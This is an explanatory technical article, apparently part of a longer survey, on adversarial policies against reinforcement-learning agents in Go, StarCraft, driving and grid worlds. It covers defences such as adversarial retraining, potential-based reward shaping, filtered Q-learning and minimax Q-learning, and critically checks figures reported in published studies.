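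*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already introduced the first, which adds training games that start from hand-made examples of the ring attack. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an adversary and a defended program took turns training against each other. For the third, they built a program on a vision transformer instead of the usual type of neural network, to see whether the network type caused the weakness.

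| Defence | New attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Non-ring attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
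| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo needs to search only about 64 positions per move to play at a superhuman level, so all of these programs except the transformer were well above that level. Searching more positions helped the programs in some cases. The separately trained adversary in the fifth row won only 4% of games when the program searched 4,096 positions. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the win rate of the adversary in the second row fell from 65% to 27% when the program searched 65,536 positions.

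The attacks also took far less computing power to train than the programs they beat. The non-ring attack used 6% as much as KataGo, and the separately trained adversary used less than 5% as much as the program that had been through nine rounds.

Defending against a fixed attack was easy. After training on the hand-made positions, KataGo never lost to the original adversary, but small variations of the ring beat it again. Human players hardly notice these variations, and the correct reply is no harder to find. Tseng and colleagues suggest that faster ways of finding attacks would help, since the adversary used 18 times as much computing power as the defence over the nine rounds.

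### Attacks by a bystander

In all these cases the adversary is the agent's opponent. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) showed that the adversary can also be a third party with no role in the agent's task, such as another car on the road. They trained neutral units in the strategy game StarCraft II and neutral vehicles in a driving simulator to make other agents fail.

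Neutral attackers do not know the agents' rewards, so they cannot directly learn to minimise them. Peng and colleagues instead rewarded attackers for damaging or delaying the agents, two common causes of failure. The attackers also see only part of the scene, and find out only at the end of an episode whether the agents succeeded. A neural network therefore estimates a reward for each step from what the attackers can see. During training, its estimates for an episode must add up to the final outcome. The attackers can use these estimates to learn which of their actions were useful long before the episode ends.

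| Task | Agents' success without attack | Agents' success under attack |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, one soldier against one | 100% | 4% |
| StarCraft, one large unit against 30 small ones | 100% | 10% |
| StarCraft, eight soldiers against eight | 95% | 8% |
| StarCraft, mixed teams of ten | 96% | 0% |
| Motorway, three agents | 100% | 12% |
| Road junction, one agent | 72% | 28% |

Both driving tasks had three attacking vehicles, so part of the drop may come from the extra traffic itself.

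Retraining against the attackers was again a poor defence. On one StarCraft map, it raised the agents' success rate under attack from 0% to 80% but lowered their success rate without an attack from 95% to 35%. CAMP, a method that protects agents against tampering with their observations, left the single soldier with a success rate of 6%. PATROL, a defence designed for two-player games, reached 82% at first, but this fell to 38% after Peng and colleagues retrained the attackers and changed their number.

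Agents that learn in competition can also be exploited. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment with the fighting game Street Fighter, in which newly trained opponents looked for weaknesses in agents produced by several methods. Training against a varied population of opponents generally produced more robust agents than single-player training, but no existing method reliably produced agents that could not be exploited.

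### A defence with a proof

Retraining fails partly because the agent adapts to one adversary and may become worse against others. Liu and colleagues measure a policy's robustness by the agent's expected reward against the adversary that lowers it most. A policy is more exploitable when that reward is lower. They developed a training method that provably approaches the most robust policy possible.

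In each round, the adversary first finds a complete best response to the agent's current policy. The agent then takes one small step to improve against that adversary, so it never trains for long against an outdated one. When both learn at the same speed, they can cycle, as in the corner of the grid.

Finding the adversary's complete best response every time takes a lot of computation. A version that needs less has both sides take one step per round, but makes the adversary's steps much larger so that it stays close to a best response.

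Liu and colleagues proved that after enough rounds, the average exploitability of the agent's policies is within any chosen distance δ of the lowest possible value. For the first version, the number of rounds is 1/δ² times a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, the effective length of the game, and a measure of how hard the relevant states are to reach, so halving δ requires about four times as many rounds. The second version, which takes less computation, needs tiny learning rates, proportional to δ⁸ for the agent and δ⁴ for the adversary. With δ = 0.1, these factors are one in a hundred million and one in ten thousand.

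The proof covers policies stored as a table of action probabilities, not neural networks. The most robust policy can still be unsafe. If the agent on the grid has to leave the starting corner at once, its most robust first move is the coin toss, but the best adversary still hits it half the time.

In a three-card version of poker, where a computer can find best responses exactly, the method produced less exploitable policies than training both sides at the same speed. It also did better than same-speed training, self-play and a related method in simulated sumo wrestling, but Liu and colleagues had to measure robustness there with trained adversaries, so the true worst case may be worse than they measured.

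Their analysis also covers an attacker who controls the opponent only part of the time, with probability p at each step. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the attack can change the agent's expected discounted reward by at most

2p / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.9, the total reward can never exceed 10, and an attacker with 1% control can reduce it by at most 2 points. At 5% control, the bound on this loss reaches 10, so it no longer excludes even a total loss of reward. With γ = 0.99, this happens at 0.5% control. The bound is therefore useful only for short tasks or attackers with very little control.

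### How likely are these failures in use?

The 86% collision rate on the grid is the rate against an opponent that learned to cause collisions. If one opponent in a thousand behaved like this and the others never caused a collision, the agent's collision rate in use would be 0.086%. Estimating everyday risk from an adversary's success rate therefore requires some idea of how often the agent will meet such an adversary. Gleave's random and motionless opponents almost never beat the robots in most of the games, which also suggests that an adversary's success rate can be higher than the everyday risk.

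The same problem arises in testing without an adversary. Gross and colleagues looked for failures in teams of cooperating agents by choosing starting positions where the agents' Q-values disagreed. If one agent expects a total reward of 100 and its teammate expects 20, even though they share a reward, their cooperation may be about to break down. In most of the experiments, the chosen tests exposed more failures than ordinary testing. This helps find faults, but the failure rate among chosen tests is higher than the rate for starting positions drawn at random.

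Some failures are not the agent's fault. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) points out that adversarial traffic can create situations no driver could survive, such as a sudden rear-end collision from a blind spot. Training on such cases makes an agent worse at normal driving. In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026), Wei, Fan and colleagues object to treating driving as a pure contest, because real dangers are rare and the agent also has to make progress. In their method, the adversary concentrates on causing collisions, while the agent learns from both normal and adversarial driving to balance safety with efficiency.

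Another option is to restrict the adversary to rational behaviour. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), the adversary may use a strategy only if it is the best reply to some possible partner, which excludes pure sabotage. Failures against more realistic adversaries are also easier to interpret. For example, *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) shows an agent colliding with cars that turn left across its path, brake suddenly or cut in, all of which happen on real roads.

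When someone wants the agent to fail, the relevant measure is its worst-case risk rather than its average risk, because an attacker can choose the time and place and repeat whatever works. Attacks can also spread. For example, the original Go adversary won 2.5% of games against the vision transformer without having trained against it, and people can copy the ring attack by hand.

Trained adversaries can miss that worst case. In the nine rounds of Go training, the adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did rather badly, which made the programs they faced look robust. The round-nine adversary then beat all of those programs, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training.

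## Can reward shaping protect an agent from an adversary?

Nouwou Mindom and colleagues defended their grid agent in two ways, one of which was to change its rewards. Reward shaping adds an extra reward F to the ordinary reward r, so the agent learns from r + F. Designers mainly use it to speed up learning. The grid agent, for example, gets no positive reward until it reaches the goal, and a bonus for getting closer could lead it there sooner.

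A badly chosen bonus changes what the agent learns to do. Suppose the designer adds 30 points for every step towards the goal and nothing for a step away, with γ = 0.9. An agent next to the goal earns 130 points by entering it. If it steps back and forth forever, it earns −1 and 29 points in turn, for a discounted total of about 132. The optimal agent therefore never enters the goal. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed that some well-known failures of this kind come from bonuses that lack a particular mathematical form, and that bonuses with this form leave the optimal policy unchanged.

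### Why potentials leave the optimal policy unchanged

Their method, potential-based reward shaping (PBRS), starts from a number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential. Moving from s to s′ then earns an extra

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains when it moves to a state with a much higher potential and pays when it moves back. Over a whole run, nearly all of these payments cancel. For three steps, from s0 to s3, the discounted total is

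γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0) + γ(γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)) + γ²(γΦ(s3) − Φ(s2)) = γ³Φ(s3) − Φ(s0)

After T steps, the total is γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s0). If the run goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. If the run ends, the designer can make the term zero by giving the final state a potential of zero. Either way only −Φ(s0) remains, and that does not depend on what the agent does. Shaping therefore changes the expected reward of every policy by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. In terms of optimal Q-values:

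Q_shaped(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

In an earlier example, moving right had a Q-value of 21.5 and a 10% risk of a collision, while a safe detour had a Q-value of 20. If the current state has a potential of 8, shaping lowers both Q-values by 8, to 13.5 and 12, so the optimal agent still moves right and accepts the risk.

A designer cannot get round this by giving dangerous states a very low potential, because the agent recovers the penalty when it leaves them. Suppose every state in which the adversary is next to the agent has a potential of −50, and all other states have zero. Entering such a state reduces the reward by 45. Leaving it on the next step adds 50, which is worth 45 after discounting, so the two cancel. They cancel even if the agent leaves by colliding, because a collision ends the episode and the final potential is zero. The reward for the step on which it crashes is then −100 +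 50 = −50.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any change to the rewards other than PBRS or multiplication by a positive constant can make a suboptimal policy look optimal in some MDP. A designer who knows nothing about the environment therefore has no other way to be sure of preserving the original task. This is a limitation when the goal is to prevent collisions, because a dangerous policy that is optimal under the original rewards remains optimal under PBRS.

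### What shaping can still change

The theorem describes the optimal policy, but real agents stop training before they reach it. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that PBRS with a fixed potential Φ has the same effect on a Q-learner's updates as adding Φ(s) to its initial Q-values. Experience gradually overwrites these initial values, but after a limited number of episodes they may still influence which moves the agent prefers. They also influence where it goes during training, and so how often it crashes.

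The grid agents trained for 2,000 episodes. At that point, a shaped agent could easily be much safer than an unshaped one, even though both would reach equally good policies after unlimited training in a fixed environment.

How much a potential helps depends on details that seem minor, such as the initial Q-values. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gave an agent on a 25-by-25 grid the best possible potential, the optimal value of each state. With this potential, the optimal move in each state earns a shaped reward of zero and every other move earns less. The agent learned quickly when all Q-values started at zero, but it had not converged after 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1.

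The reason lies in the first update. If all entries start at Q₀, an entry rises after its first update only if

r + F > (1 − γ) Q₀

When Q-values start at Q₀ = 1, the Q-value of a good move that earns zero reward drops, so the agent tries something else. When they start at Q₀ = −1, the Q-value of a mildly bad move can rise, and the agent repeats it. A good potential function should raise the Q-values of moves to states with higher potential and lower the rest. Müller and Kudenko show that a designer can often achieve this by adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state.

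The original theorem does not cover an agent facing an adversary that learns, and neither does Q-learning's convergence proof. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the theorem to several learners, showing that shaping neither creates nor removes Nash equilibria, which are combinations of policies where no player can do better by changing its own policy alone. This is because an equilibrium consists of mutual best replies. When the adversary's policy is fixed, the agent faces an ordinary MDP, where shaping does not change its best replies, and the same holds for the adversary when the agent's policy is fixed.

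However, shaping can affect which equilibrium the learners reach. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road avoid a crash if both keep left or both keep right. If the left verge is icy, a potential that favours the right could make the outcome safer without changing the game. In a purely competitive two-player game, reaching a different equilibrium would not raise the agent's expected reward, because it is the same in every equilibrium. The grid game is not purely competitive, because a timeout hurts the agent without rewarding the adversary, so some equilibria may be better for the agent than others. Two Q-learners may also never converge to an equilibrium.

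### Conditions for the cancellation

The cancellation fails if an episode ends in a state whose potential is not zero. If the final state has a potential of 10 and the agent reaches it on the fifth step, the agent keeps an extra 0.9⁵ × 10 = 5.9 points, which makes ending there look better than it is. Marek Grześ identified this problem in 2017. Müller and Kudenko point out that the final potential must also be zero when a time limit cuts the episode short.

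Getting this right can still cause trouble during training. Müller and Kudenko tested a grid with a reward of −1 per step, γ = 0.95 and a limit of 250 steps. When all Q-values start at zero, their formula for the best constant lowers the potential of every ordinary state by 20. Any step that ends the episode then earns 20 extra points, even if the episode ends because time runs out. Some agents found the goal very quickly, but others got stuck moving in and out of the cell where an earlier episode had timed out, and never recovered within the training budget. With unlimited training, random exploration would eventually lead them to the goal.

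Potentials may change during training, which matters for a potential that the agent estimates from experience. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the optimal policy survives if the shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t is the time of arrival in s and t′ the time of arrival in s′. The program has to subtract the same number on leaving a state that it used on arrival. If it added a potential of 4 and has since revised its estimate to 6, subtracting 6 leaves an error of 2 points. Wiewiora's equivalence no longer applies to changing potentials, so they are not simply a head start. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, compares twelve families of methods whose guidance changes during training, and lists the relationship between the speed of those changes and the stability of learning as unresolved.

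Some extensions of the theorem have turned out to be wrong. According to Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, a 2015 method was supposed to turn any reward into a potential that depends on state, action and time. In 2022, other researchers showed that this conversion can change the optimal policy.

Forbes and colleagues also found that methods proven to preserve the optimal policy can be of little use in long episodes. They tested several on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, where agents usually need a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations. In one method, the agent collects these bonuses and loses them all on the last step. The deduction must offset discounting to cancel a bonus exactly, so with γ = 0.99, one point received 1,000 steps before the end requires a deduction of about 23,000 points. None of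 the existing methods that preserve the optimal policy did better than the plain exploration bonus.

Their method, ADOPS, did better. It uses the agent's estimates of future reward to check whether a bonus would make a worse action look better than the best one, and adjusts the bonus only when it would. This allows bonuses that no potential function can produce. Ng and colleagues' converse still holds, because ADOPS relies on information about the particular environment. But ADOPS also preserves the optimal policy, even if that policy is dangerous.

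### The two potentials on the grid

Nouwou Mindom and colleagues tested two potentials against the learning adversary. One is based on distance. They print it as the Manhattan distance to the goal, meaning the number of horizontal and vertical steps needed to get there:

Φ(s) = Manhattan(s, g)

This formula gives the highest potential to the cells farthest from the goal. The usual choice is the negative distance, which Müller and Kudenko used on their own grid. Nouwou Mindom and colleagues do not report a discount factor, but with γ = 0.9 the shaping rewards for an agent five steps from the goal are:

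| Move | Distance as printed | Negative distance |
|---|---|---|
| One step towards the goal | −1.4 | +1.4 |
| One step away from the goal | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| No change, such as bumping into a wall | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The ordinary reward of −1 is added to the shaping reward. With the negative distance, a step towards the goal then earns 0.4 in total, a step away loses 1.4 and bumping into a wall loses 0.5. If the Q-values start at zero, only the step towards the goal raises its Q-value, which meets Müller and Kudenko's condition. With the printed sign, all three Q-values fall, and the one for the step towards the goal falls most.

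The plus sign may be a misprint. The paper does not make clear which sign the experiments used, and the good results do not show it either, because even the wrong sign leaves the optimal policy unchanged and can only misdirect the agent temporarily.

The other potential is meant to steer the agent away from places where collisions happen:

Φ(s) = r · p(s)

Here r is the ordinary reward at the agent's location, and p(s) is the share of past moves into that cell that avoided a collision. Because r is −1 in every ordinary cell, more dangerous cells have a higher potential. A cell where 95% of moves avoided a collision has a potential of −0.95, and a cell where only half did has −0.5. With γ = 0.9, moving from the safer cell to the more dangerous one earns a bonus of 0.5, and moving back incurs a penalty of about 0.36.

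Even with the sign corrected, the signal would be weak, because the potentials of two ordinary cells can differ by at most one point, compared with 100 points for a collision. The formula also gives the same cell different potentials on different visits. If the agent collides in a cell with p = 0.95, r is −100 and the potential is −95. Under the zero-potential rule, the calculation should never use this number. If the program did use it, the collision would subtract roughly another 85 points, and the defence would partly be an ordinary penalty.

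The table compares both defences with an agent that has the same view of its neighbouring cells but no shaping. The rewards are totals over 2,000 episodes.

| Agent | Final collision rate | Agent's total reward | Adversary's total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 41% | −208,903 | 76,557 |
| Distance potential | 5% | 45,240 | 10,050 |
| No-collision potential | 30% | −126,488 | 63,330 |

The distance potential worked much better, although it contains no information about the adversary. The adversary's total corresponds to about 100 collisions during training, compared with 766 without shaping. The improvement from 41% to 5% is far too large to be noise over 50 runs.

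The drop to 30% with the no-collision potential is less certain. The standard deviations were 15 percentage points without shaping and 30 with it. If these describe variation between the 50 runs, the 11-point difference is a little more than twice its standard error. Some of the other figures for this agent cannot be right. The paper gives the adversary's final reward as 10 with a standard deviation of 667, but the adversary gets either 0 or 100 points in each episode, so the standard deviation cannot be much above 50.

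Nouwou Mindom and colleagues attribute the poor result to the adversary's movement. The adversary changes position at every step, so the share of past moves that were safe poorly predicts whether the next one will be. This explanation is plausible, and the problem would remain even with the sign corrected, because a cell's record averages over times when the adversary was near and times when it was far away. A potential could instead depend on the adversary's current position, at least when the agent can see it.

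From the totals, we can estimate that the agent with the distance potential reached the goal in roughly 64% of episodes and ran out of time in about 31%. This assumes that the totals leave out the shaping rewards and that successful agents scored close to the 91 points for the shortest route.

The 5% also applies only to an adversary that learned alongside the agent. Gleave and colleagues exposed the weaknesses of their robots by freezing the trained agent and training a new adversary against it, but Nouwou Mindom and colleagues did not run this test. The distance potential probably helped during training by getting the agent to the goal before the adversary had learned to intercept it, but the resulting policy may still be predictable enough for a new adversary to exploit.

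### How large must a penalty be?

A plain penalty for collisions has no refund, so it can change the optimal policy. In the example with the risky move and the detour, the agent switches to the detour once the penalty exceeds 115. That number depends on the risk. If p is the probability of a collision and C the penalty, moving right is worth 35(1 − p) − pC, and the detour is worth 20. The agent takes the detour when

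C > (35(1 − p) − 20) / p

For the agent to avoid a 1% risk, the penalty has to exceed 1,465, and for a 0.1% risk it has to exceed 14,965. Each tenfold drop in risk requires a penalty about ten times as large.

A designer who doesn't know the risks can still calculate a sufficient penalty, provided some policy never collides. On the six-by-six grid with γ = 0.9, no policy can earn more than 32.6 points from the start, before collision penalties. A policy that never collides earns at least −10, even if it never reaches the goal. The optimal policy must do at least as well, so its expected loss from collisions cannot exceed 42.6 points. A penalty of 4,260 therefore keeps the discounted probability of a collision at or below 1%.

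Because of discounting, this limit is looser for later collisions. A collision on the 20th step has only 0.135 times the weight of one on the first step, so its probability could be as high as 7.4%. By the same calculation, guaranteeing a collision probability of at most 1% over all 100 steps of an episode requires a penalty of about 144 million. Smaller penalties may well be enough in practice, but the argument does not prove it. No penalty is enough if the adversary can always force a collision.

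Large penalties also make learning harder. According to an abstract on researcher Samer Nashed's Mila page, heavy penalties for early violations can trap an agent in a poor policy because it stops exploring risky regions that offer high rewards. On the grid, an agent that crashes a few times near the goal might learn to avoid the goal.

In *RECREG*, a paper on a method for blocking unsafe actions, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) compared ordinary Q-learning with a version that adds a fixed penalty for violating a safety rule. The penalty was 10 points in the bridge and Colour Bomb tasks. They measured safety as the share of the last 100 training episodes without a violation, averaged over ten runs.

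| Task | Required safety | Reward without penalty | Safety without penalty | Reward with penalty | Safety with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Crossing | 95% | 0.30 | 36.8% | 1.00 | 99.8% |
| Bridge Crossing V2 | 99% | 0.99 | 98.6% | 0.41 | 98.5% |
| Colour Bomb V2 | 99% | 32.7 | 0% | 20.5 | 87.7% |
| Mini Pacman | 99% | 0.99 | 39.6% | 0.93 | 88.3% |

In Bridge Crossing, where the agent has to cross a slippery grid without touching lava, the penalty improved both reward and safety. On another layout of the same task, it cut the reward by more than half and did not improve safety. In Colour Bomb V2, the agent earns points for visiting coloured cells and must avoid cells marked B. Ordinary Q-learning earned the most reward but broke the rule in every episode. PBRS cannot help in this kind of task because the reward favours breaking the rule. In Mini Pacman, where the agent faces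 a moving ghost as its adversary, the penalty more than halved the violations, but safety did not come near the required 99%. The fixed penalty reached the required average in four of the nine tasks.

### Shaping a safety cost

Under the theorem, shaping cannot change the optimum of the reward or cost the designer starts with. If that reward or cost already measures safety, the designer wants to keep its optimum, and a potential may help the agent reach it sooner. Goodall and Belardinelli tried this in a further experiment on Colour Bomb V2.

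They used a rule that depends on the past: an agent that enters a cell marked B must stay there for one more step. To follow such a rule, the learner needs an automaton, a small machine whose state records how far the run has gone towards breaking the rule. The potential belongs to the automaton's states, and the program adds the shaping term to the cost of a violation. Because the agent tries to keep costs low, a high potential now discourages it. (Goodall and Belardinelli give this automaton 22 states when they describe the experiment but 4 in their list of tasks, where the automaton with 22 states belongs to a more complicated rule.)

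They compared two ways of choosing the potential. Automated shaping gives higher values to automaton states closer to a violation, and so penalizes the agent for approaching one. Cycle-based shaping uses the number of transitions needed to return to the automaton's initial state, which encourages the agent to get back there quickly.

In the model-free version of RECREG, automated shaping made learning slightly unstable and led to a suboptimal policy, while cycle-based shaping made learning more stable and led to an optimal one. The effects were stronger for Q-learning with a fixed penalty, where automated shaping led to the safest possible policy but no reward, and cycle-based shaping improved both safety and reward. Goodall and Belardinelli take this as a sign that penalties are hard to tune, since small changes to them can upset the balance between safety and the task.

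These results cover only one task and appear only as learning curves. Both schemes also used counterfactual experience, a technique in which each step also updates the Q-values for other automaton states. Without it, both algorithms learned slowly.

Cycle-based shaping may succeed because it penalizes violations more heavily, in which case its success is not evidence for potentials. An agent cannot return to the initial state after a violation, so Goodall and Belardinelli give violating states an infinite potential. The theorem requires finite potentials, and an infinite one never cancels. Any program has to replace infinity with some large number, and unless it also returns that amount later, the agent faces a larger penalty for violations.

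## Can changing Q-learning keep an agent away from an adversary?

The other defence that Nouwou Mindom and colleagues tested changes how the agent chooses its moves and leaves the rewards unchanged. Their study makes two such changes, but only the stricter one, which they call modified Q-learning, is a defence. Every agent that can see its neighbouring cells uses the milder one, including the undefended agent that had a 41% collision rate.

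### The two rules

The milder rule is the one described earlier: a 100-point penalty for choosing a move into the adversary's cell, followed by a new choice. The agent records the penalty in a second table of Q-values, Q_obs, which it uses when the adversary is in sight:

Q_obs(s, a) ← Q_obs(s, a) + α (−100 + γ max Q_obs(s′, a′) − Q_obs(s, a))

Suppose moving right into the adversary has a value of 30, the best value in the next cell is 40, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. The update lowers the 30 to 20.6, so the agent now moves down if that move is worth 25. If moving down is worth only 15, moving right still has the highest value, and nothing in the published algorithm stops the agent from moving into the adversary.

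The notation also suggests that the table records only the agent's cell, not the adversary's. If so, a penalty learned when the adversary was to the agent's right would also discourage the agent from moving right when the adversary is below it.

In modified Q-learning, if the move with the highest Q-value leads into the adversary's cell, the agent takes the move with the second-highest Q-value, however large the gap between them. This rule applies even before penalties have accumulated. The drawings show three situations in which moving right has the highest Q-value, with A for the agent, X for the adversary, G for the goal and # for a wall.

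```
Blocked move      Meeting point     Dead end

.  .  .           .  .  X           #  #  #  #
.  A  X           .  A  .           #  .  A  X
.  .  G           .  .  G           #  #  #  #
```

When the rule blocks the move right, the agent goes down instead and can still reach the goal in two steps. But the rule applies only when the agent is following its Q-values. With ε = 0.1 and four possible moves, the agent still has a 2.5% chance of randomly moving into the adversary's cell.

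At the meeting point, the cell to the agent's right is empty, so the rule does nothing. If the adversary moves down as the agent moves right, they collide.

In the dead end, the rule sends the agent left, into the only free cell, and the adversary follows and traps it. The agent should have stayed out of the corridor, but a rule that checks only the next cell doesn't account for later danger. Goodall and Belardinelli avoid this problem in RECREG by judging an action by its long-run risk. An action counts as safe only if the probability of ever violating the safety requirement afterwards is below a limit, assuming the agent follows a backup policy trained to be as safe as possible.

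How much the second-best rule helps also depends on whether the agent and the adversary move at once or take turns, which the grid paper does not specify. If they move at once, an adversary next to the agent usually leaves its cell as the agent arrives, so the rule mostly blocks harmless moves. If they take turns, the adversary is still in its cell when the agent arrives, so the rule blocks exactly the moves that cause a collision.

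### Acting with a filter and learning without one

Modified Q-learning blocks some of the agent's actions but leaves the Q-learning update unchanged. The update still takes the maximum over all actions in the next state, including blocked ones, so the agent overestimates states where its best action is blocked.

*Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) uses a small example to show that filtering out unsafe actions after ordinary Q-learning can lead to a poor policy. The agent chooses between two paths. The upper path leads to a state with an unsafe action worth 3 points and a safe action worth 1. The lower path is safe and worth 2. Ordinary Q-learning gives the upper path a value of 3, so the agent takes it. The filter then blocks the unsafe action, and the agent gets 1 point instead of 2.

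The remedy is to take the maximum only over the actions that the filter allows in the next state:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)), with a′ restricted to the safe actions in s′

The upper path is now worth 1, and the agent chooses the lower one. Goodall and Belardinelli proved that an update restricted to safe actions converges to the best Q-values possible under that restriction. Restricting the update can also speed up learning. In tests with one tempting but unsafe path, Kalweit and colleagues' method needed 25% fewer samples than Q-learning that relied on penalties for unsafe states. With ten such paths, it needed up to 90% fewer.

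On the grid, the uncorrected update could draw the agent towards the adversary. If all Q-values start at zero and each ordinary step loses the agent a point, the values of the moves it tries soon fall below zero. A move that the filter blocks stays at zero and so looks like the best one available, which raises the values of moves into the cell where it is blocked. The agent may then keep returning to the adversary's side instead of looking for a way round. To apply the correction, the agent's state would have to include the adversary's position, because the set of safe actions depends on it.

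Random moves need a separate fix. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) restricts exploration to a set of safe states, using a random policy that a designer writes by hand or derives from data. Staying inside the safe set is trivial in some environments and difficult in others, according to the paper. On the grid, the simplest step would be to apply the filter to random moves too.

### An agent that survives but gets nowhere

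Despite these gaps, modified Q-learning almost eliminated collisions with the learning adversary. The collision counts are again calculated from the adversary's reward, at 100 points per collision.

| Agent | Final collision rate | Collisions in 2,000 episodes | Agent's total reward | Reward per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 41% | 766 | −208,903 | −104.5 |
| Modified Q-learning | 0% | 1.4 | −200,477 | −100.2 |
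| Distance potential | 5% | 100 | 45,240 | 22.6 |

The paper reports a collision rate of 0.00 for modified Q-learning with a standard deviation of 0.14, which cannot be right. Rates between 0 and 1 that average less than 0.005 cannot have a standard deviation much above 0.07. The paper lists the same standard deviation for the distance potential, so the 0.14 may be a copying error. The adversary's total of 142 points over all 50 runs is better evidence of the collision rate, and amounts to about 71 collisions in 100,000 episodes.

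The agent achieved this safety but rarely reached the goal. A timeout subtracts 100 points, so an average reward of −100.2 means that nearly every episode ended at the time limit. Even if the program subtracted 101 points for a timeout, as the final average of −101 suggests, only about 15 of 2,000 episodes could have succeeded. Nouwou Mindom and colleagues call the algorithm conservative and show an example in which the agent sees the adversary, turns aside and never reaches the goal.

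An agent that soon collides receives about the same total reward as one that hides for the whole episode. The two totals differ by only 4%, although the number of collisions differs by a factor of more than 500. Discounting separates these outcomes during learning. With γ = 0.9, a timeout is worth about −10 at the start of the episode, and an immediate collision is worth −100. The problem comes from comparing agents by their undiscounted totals. Counting goals, collisions and timeouts separately would have avoided it.

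The low collision rate is also weak evidence that the agent could avoid a skilled adversary. This adversary received a reward in only one or two episodes out of 2,000, so it had almost nothing to learn from. As with the distance potential, Nouwou Mindom and colleagues did not test the frozen agent against a newly trained adversary.

### Minimax Q-learning

Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran that kind of test on an algorithm designed for the worst case. Minimax Q-learning keeps a value Q(s, a, o) for every combination of state, agent's action a and opponent's action o. It assumes that the opponent's aims are exactly opposed to the agent's. The update is

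Q(s, a, o) ← Q(s, a, o) + α (r + γ V(s′) − Q(s, a, o))

V(s) = max over π of min over o of Σₐ π(a) Q(s, a, o)

Here π is a set of probabilities for the agent's actions. V(s) is the highest expected reward the agent can secure by choosing actions with those probabilities, even if the opponent makes the most damaging reply. The program finds π by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints.

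Suppose the agent and the opponent must both leave the same starting corner. They collide if they choose the same direction, and the route to the right is worth more to the agent if it gets through.

| Agent's reward | Opponent goes right | Opponent goes down |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goes right | −100 | 80 |
| Agent goes down | 20 | −100 |

If the agent always makes the same move, it gets −100 once the opponent has learned to match it. If the agent instead goes right with probability p, its expected reward is 20 − 120p when the opponent goes right and 180p − 100 when the opponent goes down. The lower of these is highest at p = 0.4, where both equal −28.

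This guarantee applies to the expected reward rather than the probability of a collision. An opponent that always goes down hits the agent 60% of the time, but the agent's reward still averages −28 because it earns a reward of 80 each time it succeeds. Choosing moves with a fair coin would limit the collision probability to 50%, but the expected reward could then fall to −40. To minimize the collision probability, a designer would have to give the learner a reward of −1 for a collision and 0 for everything else.

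Littman tested the algorithm on a simple soccer game on a four-by-five grid. Two players used minimax Q-learning and two used ordinary Q-learning. Each trained for a million steps, either against an opponent that moved at random or against a copy of the same algorithm. Littman then froze each player's policy and trained a challenger to beat it.

| Player | Wins against random play | Wins against a hand-written opponent | Wins against its challenger |
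|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax, trained against random play | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax, trained against minimax | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning, trained against random play | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0% |
| Q-learning, trained against Q-learning | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0% |

The player that did best in the first two tests was a Q-learner, but it did not win a single game against its challenger. Ordinary Q-learning produces deterministic policies, and in this game every deterministic attack has a perfect defence. The minimax players did much better, though a fully trained one should have won half its games. Littman concluded that a million steps of training had not been enough.

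Caution also slowed scoring against weak opponents. In 100,000 steps of play against random moves, the minimax players finished 6,500 and 7,200 games, while the Q-learner trained against random play finished 11,300. All of them won almost every game.

In *A Retrospective for "Markov Games that People Play"*, Littman recalls that he had no proof of convergence at the time. He and Csaba Szepesvári later supplied one. *A Multi-Step Minimax Q-Learning Algorithm for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2024) proves convergence for a version that looks several steps ahead.

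The retrospective also describes how an uncooperative opponent may keep the agent out of large parts of the game during training, so that the agent plays badly there. On the grid, an adversary that always struck in the starting corner would leave the agent with no experience near the goal. Littman prefers the guarantees of R-Max, an algorithm that builds a model of the game and assumes that unfamiliar states offer the highest possible reward. This assumption draws the agent towards those states, and the number of steps on which it plays much worse than optimally has a polynomial bound.

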